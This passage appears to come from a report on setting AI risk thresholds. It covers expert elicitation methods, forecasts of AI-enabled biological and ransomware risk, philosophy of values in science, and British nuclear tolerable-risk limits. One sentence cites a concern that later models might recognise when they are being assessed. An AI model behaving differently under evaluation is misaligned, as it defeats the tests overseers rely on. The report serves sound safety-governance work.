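Two established protocols cover most of this procedure. One is IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts make private estimates, compare and discuss them, and then revise them privately, and the organisers combine the results. For each question, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. An expert might give a best guess of 10%, a range of 5% to 15%, and a confidence of 60%. To make answers comparable, organisers usually rescale every range to the same confidence, such as 80%. Here they would multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives a range of 3.3% to 16.7%.

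The word "plausible" can let value judgments into IDEA estimates, because a worried expert may raise the upper limit to make sure that nobody ignores the worst case. The confidence question helps detect some of this, since an honest expert who widens the range should also report more confidence that it contains the true value. The discussion is harder to control. When a participant argues that a high figure is "more responsible", the facilitator should ask whether the participant also thinks it more likely to be correct.

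In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the experts read a common summary of the evidence and privately give limits, a median and usually quartiles, which divide the range into four equally probable parts. The facilitator draws a probability curve from each expert's numbers and leads a discussion. The group then agrees on one curve that would represent the beliefs of a rational, impartial observer who had heard everything.

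In SHELF, a summary titled "Threat briefing" sets a tone before anyone has made an estimate. The final step is riskier, because a group asked "Which figure can we all stand behind?" may negotiate a prudent number instead of an accurate one. The facilitator should keep asking what the observer would believe. IDEA has a practical advantage for setting thresholds because each expert gives a separate final estimate, so a company can check whether the threshold depends on whose estimate it uses. A SHELF panel can offer nearly the same by publishing the individual curves next to the agreed one.

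### Forecasts of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, is the largest study of expert views on language models and biological weapons, and it used a procedure close to the one above. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached each of several capabilities, or that companies and governments had taken particular precautions.

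| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards against misuse of models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

These are factual questions, and no expert had to decide whether 1.5% was too much. The institute made the value choices itself when it picked 100,000 deaths and a single year, and readers can see those choices. The last two rows would be especially useful for setting a threshold, because they separate the danger of a capability from the effect of the precautions. Many people combine the two when they say a model is too dangerous to release.

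Subtracting 0.3% from 1.5% may not isolate the marginal risk, because an expert who hears that AI has matched top virologists by early 2026 may also conclude that AI is improving quickly at everything else, and raise the estimate partly for that reason. A panel that wants r(k) has to ask experts to compare two worlds that differ only in whether the model is available.

The experts were also badly wrong about timing. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This error doesn't show that the 1.5% was wrong, but it does show why a panel should tie its estimates to test results instead of dates. A threshold that depended on the forecast date would have taken effect more than five years late.

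A later survey asked for forecasts that could be checked against a measured result. Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

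| | Internet alone | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The virologists did worst, although the trial was about laboratory work. As Parry and colleagues say, one small comparison can't establish that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject. But it is a good reason to run a trial where possible, and to be somewhat suspicious of specialists' confidence about what novices can do, since people who have worked in a laboratory for twenty years may have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

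The same forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. By then o3 had matched the virologists, so the earlier panel's answers would have suggested a figure nearer 1.5%. The two panels had different members, and perhaps many in the second were not thinking of o3's score. But a company that had adopted 1.5% as soon as o3 passed the test would have been using five times the second panel's median.

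After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with newer models and 5% without. The median estimate then rose to 0.7%. A threshold panel needs almost exactly this kind of question, which gives a checkable trial result and then asks for a probability. Estimates also varied much less in this second round, after the forecasters had seen the trial results and each other's forecasts. They may have learned something, or may partly have moved towards the group.

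A single researcher can also build the whole chain of estimates and ask others to check it. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. This approach takes less work than a full elicitation, but reviewers who see the answer first may stay close to it. The report also converts the added risk into 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. The number of deaths follows from factual estimates, but the dollar figure, at roughly $8 million per death, also depends on how much someone thinks preventing a death is worth.

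### A panel on ransomware

The most detailed AI elicitation so far split the question into much smaller parts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. For one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, they ran a Delphi study (a survey of experts in repeated rounds) using the IDEA protocol. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part.

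Murray and colleagues defined capability levels concretely. They took five tasks from each of two hacking tests and set each level by the hardest task a model could solve. Cybench has 40 puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team needed. BountyBench uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each of ten factors, at each of five levels, every expert answered IDEA's four-part question and gave reasons. Each person therefore gave 50 sets of estimates, then attended an online workshop and completed a second round. Such a study takes weeks or months of skilled people's time, which partly explains why 34 of those invited did not take part.

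The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. They also differed more about quantities as the tasks became harder. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave identical answers for all five levels of one factor, which would mean that solving harder problems makes no difference to an attacker. Either answer could conceivably be a considered opinion, so panels need experts to give written reasons.

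Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as one might expect if they took disagreement seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38. Ranges from the same panel therefore don't all mean the same thing, and an organiser who gives more weight to narrow ranges may be rewarding overconfidence.

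The experts supplied only factual estimates, but the research team's earlier decisions shaped what they estimated. The team counted only economic losses, assumed that attackers could use all of a model's dangerous abilities, and did not model new defences. It did not hide these decisions, and most were reasonable simplifications, but a regulator who cares mainly about harm to hospital patients would need a different study.

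The study's main result is also in the wrong form for the threshold rule. It is an expected yearly loss, while the rule compares the probability of a harm of fixed size with a tolerance. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean a thousand attacks a year that cost $1 million each, or a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a stated loss, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

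### Language models as substitute experts

Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented cybersecurity experts, and used its estimates for the other eight attack models. On the ransomware model, which human experts had also assessed, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's. The two panels could easily put the threshold at different levels, even with the same tolerance. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI, even though they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

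Simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers gave answers between 0% and 70%. The models' agreement is not reassuring, because they learn from much of the same text, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is somewhat circular, especially if later models can recognise when they are part of an assessment. Participants in their workshop were concerned about the method but strongly wanted to test it, because the alternative is often no estimate at all.

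Until those tests exist, a language model is probably more useful for checking the questionnaire. The organisers can ask it to find three different meanings of each question, and rewrite any question where it finds three before the nine experts see it.

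## Value choices that remain inside factual estimates

Asking experts for a probability instead of asking "Is this model dangerous?" removes the most obvious value judgment from their answers. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether others remain. Their debate is about inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim. Each error has different consequences, and if experts can't avoid weighing them, even a carefully run panel's factual estimates will partly reflect its members' values.

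### Rudner's argument from the cost of mistakes

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that scientists have to make value judgments in their work. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand much better evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

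Rudner thought the usual arguments for values in science were too weak. One is that scientists choose which problems to study, but a critic can reply that this choice comes before the science begins. Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough, however, is part of the science itself. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

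Suppose two experts both believe there is a 5% chance that an AI model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A company asks them to say yes or no to whether the model can do this. One says no, because 95% seems sure enough, and the other says yes, because of how many people might die if "no" were wrong. They agree about the evidence. Rudner's argument holds for any panel that has to answer yes or no.

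### Jeffrey's reply and the error-cost formula

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. If a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus, the evidence may be good enough for a vet to give the vaccine to a pet monkey but not for a doctor to give it to a child, so no single verdict on the batch suits both. Applying the stricter standard to both would make the vet throw away usable vaccine. Jeffrey's solution is for the laboratory to report a probability and let the doctor and the vet decide for themselves.

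They can do this by comparing the expected costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability of danger. Precautions turn out to be a mistake if there was no danger, so the expected cost of that error is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Doing nothing is a mistake if there was danger, at an expected cost of p × C(miss). Precautions are the better choice when p × C(miss) is greater than (1 − p) × C(false alarm), which rearranges to:

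act when p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), so it makes sense to act above 1%. Suppose a vet and a doctor both accept the laboratory's estimate that the batch has a 0.5% chance of contamination. If the vet considers a miss 99 times worse, she would use the batch. If the doctor considers a miss 999 times worse, he should act above 0.1% and would throw it away.

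Only the ratio of the costs matters, as Jeffrey points out. A decision-maker who doesn't want to put a price on a death can instead say how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss. The break-even tolerance of 0.02% a year in the earlier example follows from the same formula. A false alarm there costs $200 million in unnecessary safeguards. A miss costs $1 trillion minus the $200 million saved on safeguards. The two costs add up to $1 trillion, and $200 million is 0.02% of that.

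### Whether a probability is already a verdict

Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that a probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and has therefore made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that this and other difficulties "may be fatal" to the idea that scientists should only assign probabilities. Half a century later, Douglas (2007) renewed the objection in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. An estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong, and someone has to judge whether it is reliable enough. That decision still involves a value judgment, which is harder to see than one made directly about the original hypothesis.

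This objection is partly right. An expert who says 5% may be expressing a strength of belief, much as a gambler does by accepting certain odds. The harm from missing a danger is no reason to believe in it more strongly, and an expert who believes 5% but reports 10% out of worry has given the wrong answer. But the expert also has to decide when to stop reading and checking, and it is reasonable to work longer on a question when a mistake could kill thousands of people. That decision depends on values, and it affects how reliable the 5% is.

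How much the expert's stopping point matters depends on how far more work could move the estimate. If more work could only change 5% to 4% or 6%, and the decision-maker will act above 1%, the stopping point makes no difference. Estimates of AI risk are often much less stable. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts covered a 200-fold range. A panel that published only the median would treat that spread as unimportant, and its readers might well disagree.

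### Three readings of the same rat livers

Jeffrey's solution works best if nobody made value judgments while preparing the evidence. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, uses research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, to argue that scientists make such judgments at every stage of their work. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave female rats one of three daily doses of dioxin for two years, with about 50 rats at each dose. They counted the tumours on slides of liver tissue and compared these rats with others that received no dioxin. A pathologist reread the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry.

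The three readings produced different counts from the same slides. By 1990 a new classification was supposed to make the categories clearer, but the seven pathologists still disagreed and had to settle cases by majority vote. Their reading led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide of rat liver harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is. Calling them all cancers will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry will pay for unnecessary controls. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, because a lenient pathologist would then be equally lenient with the untreated rats. But the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, and most of the borderline cases were among them.

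Scientists also had to choose how to interpret the counts. Rats on the lowest dose didn't have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, which might mean a small enough dose is harmless. But if that dose gave cancer to one extra rat in every hundred, a group of 50 would contain half an extra case on average, which the study couldn't have detected. Toxicologists who assume there is a safe dose and those who assume the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero can both defend their reading of the data. Douglas argues that scientists should consider the consequences of each error when they choose between such assumptions.

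People who grade AI tests have much the same problem as the pathologists. Suppose a model gives 50 answers about a failed laboratory procedure, and the graders find 10 clearly useful, 34 clearly useless and 6 debatable. The success rate is 20% if they fail the debatable answers and 32% if they pass them. An expert who sees only the 20% will give a probability that reflects the graders' choice to fail the debatable answers.

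Douglas is right that such choices exist and can change the result. But instead of settling them by their own values, the graders can report both rates, and the panel can estimate the risk from each. Douglas replies that scientists often can't say how much an early choice has affected the result. For example, epidemiologists rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Douglas adds that policy makers usually lack the expertise to interpret raw data. These are good reasons to let experts make many small choices, provided they record the ones that could change the answer.

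In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, Douglas allows values only to determine how much an uncertainty matters, not to replace evidence. But *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, objects that asking scientists to weigh the consequences for society will politicise their advice further, especially when a policy is expensive and some groups would lose from it. AI thresholds fit that description, so experts should pass any choice large enough to matter on to the decision-maker.

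### Reporting scales and hedged advice

Experts may also have to make value judgments when they report their conclusions. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) revives Rudner's conclusion by considering how advisers must report to policy makers on a scale that may not fit their beliefs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10% and "unlikely" for probabilities up to 33%. An expert who thinks a probability is somewhere between 5% and 15% has no ideal phrase. "Very unlikely" may reassure people too much, and "unlikely" may alarm them unnecessarily, so the expert has to consider which would be worse.

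Steele also uses the difference between private and public decisions to complete Rudner's argument about probabilities. A skater can act on their own beliefs about the ice, but an adviser has to settle on a statement that strangers will rely on, which is closer to accepting a hypothesis.

The problem with scales arises whenever they are coarser than the expert's belief, so a panel can reduce it by using a finer scale. The IDEA protocol would let this expert report a range of 5% to 15%. Someone eventually has to turn that range into a yes or no, but the decision-maker can do this instead of the expert.

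*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) develops this remedy into a general defence of value-free advice. Betz thinks the critics have assumed that policy makers need unhedged statements, such as "dioxins cause cancer". Experts can instead give a range, show the results of several models, attach a condition such as "if we accept this error rate", or admit that they don't know. IPCC guidance lists six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a different kind of statement for each. Douglas worries that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong. Betz replies that experts can keep weakening a statement until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns, so that any remaining doubt makes no practical difference.

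AI testers could often follow this advice by reporting what happened in their tests. For example, they could write "Five testers spent 40 hours each and none of them got working instructions," which is nearly certain and which a company can still use, instead of "This model cannot help a novice grow a virus," which might easily be false.

Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, doubt that experts can usually hedge this much without making their advice useless. Very few general claims about vaccines or the climate are as certain as the claim that coal burns. A forecast that the average temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century is safe, but too broad to plan with. Ward and Creel also cite the objection that deciding which doubts are reasonable is itself a value judgment. Another reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free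 Ideal*, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims.

Betz is right that experts needn't turn an uncertain estimate into a plain verdict. But they still have to decide which doubts to mention, because a report that listed them all would be too long to read. An honest range may also fail to settle the decision. If a model's added risk is between 0.005% and 0.5% a year and the tolerance is 0.02%, the evidence doesn't show whether the risk is tolerable. The decision-maker then knows that the choice depends on which error would be worse, and that the experts haven't already made it.

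### How hard to look for a capability

Testers may fail to find a dangerous ability because the model lacks it or because they didn't try hard enough. They can try harder by rewording their questions, giving the model tools, allowing it more attempts or retraining it to stop refusing. This takes time, so at some point they have to stop and call the ability absent.

The right stopping point depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose testers start with a 20% probability that a model has the ability, and a week's work would reveal it 80% of the time if it were there. After one unsuccessful week, the probability that the model has it anyway is:

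(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%

It falls to 0.99% after a second unsuccessful week, 0.2% after a third and 0.04% after a fourth. The error-cost formula then shows how long to continue:

| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Treat the ability as present above | Unsuccessful weeks before calling it absent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | 1 |
| 99 times | 1% | 2 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 4 |

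A team that stops after one week and reports "no dangerous capability found" has therefore made a value judgment, probably without meaning to. The calculation ignores the cost of testing and overstates the benefit of the later weeks, because testers who overlooked a technique in the first week may well overlook it in the fourth.

The best remedy is for the decision-maker to state before testing starts how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, for example that one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. The testers can then plan their work around that ratio. They should report what they tried, how long they spent and how likely it is that they missed something, so that a reader who weighs the two errors differently can ask for more testing.

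### Which baseline to subtract

The choice of baseline for marginal risk can matter more than anything the experts estimate. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack would be 0.3% without capable AI models and is 0.5% with the ones that rivals already sell. A company's new model, which is about as capable as theirs, would raise the chance to 0.51%. If it were the only capable model in the world, it would raise the chance from 0.3% to 0.5%. Its marginal risk is therefore 0.01 percentage points compared with the present world and 0.2 percentage points compared with a world without capable models. With a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points, the model is acceptable only if the baseline is the present world.

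Both figures can be accurate. Evidence could settle a disagreement among experts about whether attackers would use a rival's model if this one were unavailable, but not one about whether a company is responsible only for the difference its own decision makes or also for its part in a harm that several companies cause together. If companies are responsible only for the difference they make, ten of them could release models one after another, each adding 0.04% to a baseline that includes the earlier releases, and all stay within the 0.05% limit while the total risk rises by 0.4%.

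Experts should report the total risk and the marginal risk against both baselines. Whoever is responsible for the threshold should decide which figure it limits before seeing the estimates, because a company that has already seen them will be tempted to choose the smallest.

### Cautious or central assumptions

Risk modellers often make cautious assumptions where data are thin, and these compound, as in the earlier example of four doublings. Suppose a model multiplies five uncertain quantities. For each one, the experts give a median and a 10% chance that the true value is more than three times that median. A modeller who uses three times the median for all five gets a result 3⁵ = 243 times as large as using the medians would give.

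Using a high estimate for each of the five quantities is far more cautious than it sounds, because they are unlikely to all be high at once. If they vary independently and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, there is a 10% chance that the true result is more than about 12 times the median. A modeller who wanted a figure with only a 10% chance of being too low has overshot it by a factor of 20.

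Multiplying the medians isn't neutral either. On the same assumptions, the average result is about six times the median, because a few very high values pull the average up. A tolerance based on expected losses should be compared with the average, so a modeller who multiplies five medians and calls the result a "central estimate" would make the AI system look about six times safer than it should.

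The panel can avoid most of this by keeping the full range for each quantity, combining the ranges, and reporting the median, the average and the 90th percentile of the final result. If experts hold rival theories, as the toxicologists did about safe doses, the panel should report a result for each theory and explain the consequences of relying on that theory if it is wrong.

### Which harms to count

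Inductive risk is about wrong answers, so it doesn't cover the choice of question. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to inductive risk and too little to the other ways scientists influence policy, such as helping to decide which options and outcomes policy makers consider. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI companies decide at the planning stage, before analysing any risk, which impacts to emphasise and which people to involve.

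Even counting deaths involves a value choice. Suppose one attack kills 1,000 elderly people who would have lived another five years on average, and another kills 200 children who would have lived another 70. The first causes five times as many deaths, but the second results in more lost years of life, 14,000 compared with 5,000. A cyberattack that cut off electricity to a million homes for a week might cause hardly any deaths, so a panel that counted only deaths would give it almost no weight.

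Company thresholds often use words such as "severe" and "dangerous", which leave these choices open. Philosophers call such words thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at the same time. Some, including Hilary Putnam, have argued that nobody can fully separate the facts from the values in them. Betz treats this as a separate objection to value-free science, one that hedging doesn't answer.

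A panel could define a severe attack as one that kills more than 1,000 people. This definition would lose part of the meaning of "severe", even though it would seem to confine the value judgment to the choice of deaths as the measure and 1,000 as the limit. Someone who had learned only the definition wouldn't know what to say about an attack that left people without electricity for a week, although anyone who understood why people fear severe attacks would see that it might qualify.

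To set a threshold, experts need a substitute for "severe" that they can estimate, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The substitute doesn't have to mean exactly the same thing, provided somebody checks the difference. The panel should ask the decision-maker whether the substitute covers their concerns, and experts should take part in that conversation because they may know of harms nobody else has considered. The panel should also report deaths, injuries and economic losses separately, so that people with other priorities can weigh them differently.

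### Imperfect separation can still be useful

The critics have shown that experts can't separate facts from values perfectly, because somebody always has to decide when to stop testing and which doubts to leave out. A panel's estimates are therefore not value-free, but trying to separate facts from values can still be useful, depending on how much of the influence of values the panel can remove or reveal.

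Asking experts A and B only for estimates kept a tenfold difference in their tolerances out of the answers. If debatable test results still move a success rate between 20% and 32%, a factor of 1.6, the remaining problem is much smaller, and the panel can report it. But a panel that separates out the tolerance and overlooks the choice of baseline may have left a twentyfold value choice inside its estimates, so it should look for the largest choices first.

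Several philosophers defend value freedom in roughly this modest sense. In the version Dressel discusses in *Inductive risk*, scientists should avoid significant value judgments "as much as possible". Menon and Stegenga (2023) argue in *Sisyphean science* that value freedom is worth pursuing, and Betz also regards it as an ideal to approach. Douglas rejects the ideal but still distinguishes evidence from values, and wants public debate to cover both what the evidence indicates and which errors people are willing to risk. People could hardly have that debate without separating evidence from values at least roughly.

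Ward and Creel reject Betz's defence but still think scientists should often hedge what they tell the public. A hedged claim can give a reason to people who don't share the standards behind an unhedged one. A government that is more cautious than an AI company can make little use of the company's statement that a model is safe, but it can use a report that the model adds 0.01% a year to the risk of an attack compared with the present world, or 0.2% compared with a world without AI.

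## How to establish what level of risk is tolerable

A government that knows a model adds 0.01% a year to the risk of an attack must still decide how much added risk to tolerate. British nuclear regulators once had to explain publicly how they chose their limits. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, complained in 1986 that people had too little information to understand how the state regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). *The tolerability of risk* explains the reasoning behind the British limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, which is simple enough for anyone to dispute.

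### Risks that people already accept

HSE started from risks that people in Britain were already running:

| Yearly risk of death | Who ran it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Someone who climbed rocks alone for five hours every weekend |
| 1 in 1,000 | High-risk groups in dangerous industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The average person, from traffic accidents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Workers in the very safest parts of industry |
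| 1 in a million | The average person, from a gas fire or explosion at home |
| 1 in 10 million | The average person, from lightning |

HSE set the limit for workers at about 1 in 1,000, the highest risk that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Members of the public had not chosen to work at the plant, and HSE wrote that it "seems clear" their limit should be at least ten times stricter. It therefore set their limit at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the risk from road accidents. HSE chose 1 in a million as the level below which further spending on safety would be unreasonable, because a risk that small doesn't worry people or change what they do, provided it brings some benefit and someone takes proper precautions.

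A later inquiry, into a new station at Hinkley Point, proposed 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general but adopted the stricter figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could achieve it. If new reactors had been harder to make safe, the benchmark might well have been laxer, even if HSE had placed the same value on life.

The method assumes that people know the risks they run, could avoid them, and get something in return. But a miner may know the danger and still have no other job to go to. The factor of ten between workers and the public is not based on a calculation, and someone who thought consent mattered more could as easily have chosen a hundred.

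People also object to some risks far more than their size would suggest. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the example of a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993 on which four young people died. The historical risk of death in such activities was low, but the public supported a licensing system of the kind that Britain normally reserves for hazards such as explosives and nuclear installations. People reasonably expected very high standards from anyone who took other people's children out to sea, an expectation that death rates would not have revealed.

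The main problem with applying a limit on individual risk to AI is that AI could expose so many people. If a plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, one of them will die every ten years on average. If an AI model exposed all 8 billion people in the world to the same risk, 800,000 would die every year. Even at the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million, 8,000 would die every year.

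### Limits copied from other industries

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, according to Koessler and colleagues, which may be why so many of them use 1 in a million a year for individuals. Copying avoids a long argument and treats industries consistently. But it assumes that the original limit was right and that the two activities have similar benefits and alternatives. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, a competing way to generate electricity. A similar comparison is much harder for a general-purpose AI model because it does so many different things.

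Limits for large accidents vary so widely that a company could find a precedent for almost any tolerance it wanted. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the most lenient limit is British and covers the transport of dangerous substances. The regulator accepts a chance of up to 1 in a million a year and considers anything above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. The strictest is Swiss and covers tunnels and fixed installations. That regulator accepts up to 1 in 100 billion a year and considers anything above 1 in a billion unacceptable. An annual chance of 1 in 10 million would therefore be well within the accepted range in Britain but a hundred times too high in Switzerland.

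Countries can set different risk limits for the same technology. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that the United States requires the annual risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000, while France requires it to stay below 1 in 100,000.

Some limits also rest on a single political decision. HSE proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure goes back to a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An epidemic that someone started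 with an AI model's help surely resembles an industrial accident even less than a stadium crush does, so the criterion may not be valid there either.

A panel can still use precedents by showing decision-makers half a dozen of them, explaining the reason for each, and asking which reasons apply to AI. Presenting a single precedent without its history is more dangerous, because the precedent then looks like a technical standard.

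### Limits that tighten as the death toll rises

Someone who does borrow a limit for 50 deaths needs a way to extend it to 100,000. Regulators often use a frequency-number limit, which in its simplest form is:

F(N) = C ÷ Nᵃ

F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. C sets how strict the limit is overall, and the exponent a sets how much rarer an accident must be as it gets larger. Suppose a regulator tolerates accidents with ten or more deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year. The limits for larger accidents are then:

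| Deaths, at least | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a trillion |

With a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so every death counts the same. With a = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, as in the Dutch nuclear rule mentioned earlier. For accidents that kill 100,000 people, the two limits differ by a factor of 10,000, and we could not determine which exponent is correct from any discovery about epidemics.

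There are decent reasons to choose an exponent above 1. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals, destroy whole communities and leave nobody to help the survivors. But experts can estimate some of these effects, and if they have already included the extra deaths in N, a higher exponent counts those deaths twice. Another reason against a higher exponent is that a family that loses someone in a car crash has lost as much as one that loses someone in an epidemic. Once the experts have made their estimates, the remaining question is whether 100,000 deaths at once are worse than 100,000 deaths one at a time, and by how much.

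Extending HSE's criterion for 50 deaths to 100,000 deaths gives a limit of 1 in 10 million a year if a = 1, and 1 in 20 billion if a = 2. In the earlier example, experts A and B put the added risk from even a level 1 model at between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, so every model would need safeguards under either limit. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic of that size in 2028 at 0.3% before assuming any new AI capability, which is 30,000 times the looser limit. This may mean that the world already tolerates far too much biological risk, but a company could comply with either limit only by treating every model as dangerous, because no existing elicitation could show that a model's added risk was below even 1 in 10 million.

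Frequency-number limits can also give perverse results, because an activity has to satisfy them at every size of accident. In the column for a = 1, the limit for 100 deaths is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year. A factory whose only possible accident would kill 100 people, and has a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening each year, fails this limit even though it kills only 0.002 people a year on average. A second factory that is exactly at the limit for every size of accident from one death to 100,000 passes, even though it kills about 0.0125 people a year on average, six times as many. A panel that uses such a limit should therefore also report the expected number of deaths.

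### Cost-benefit analysis and the ALARP rule

The break-even calculation described earlier gives a tolerable level of risk once someone has put a value on preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, which it took from the government's appraisals of new road schemes, and it thought higher values appropriate for risks that people particularly dread. So even a cost-benefit analysis may rely on a figure copied from another field. Koessler and colleagues found few regulators who had systematically used cost-benefit analysis to set a limit, but they suggest that it may be necessary for AI, because perhaps no other industry has comparable benefits.

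HSE objects that a pure comparison of costs and benefits places no upper limit on risk, so a profitable enough activity could justify almost any danger to people nearby. A pure rule of equal protection for everyone often leads regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, at a cost out of all proportion to the benefit. HSE points out that requiring the best available technology everywhere would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory, because such a rule ignores costs.

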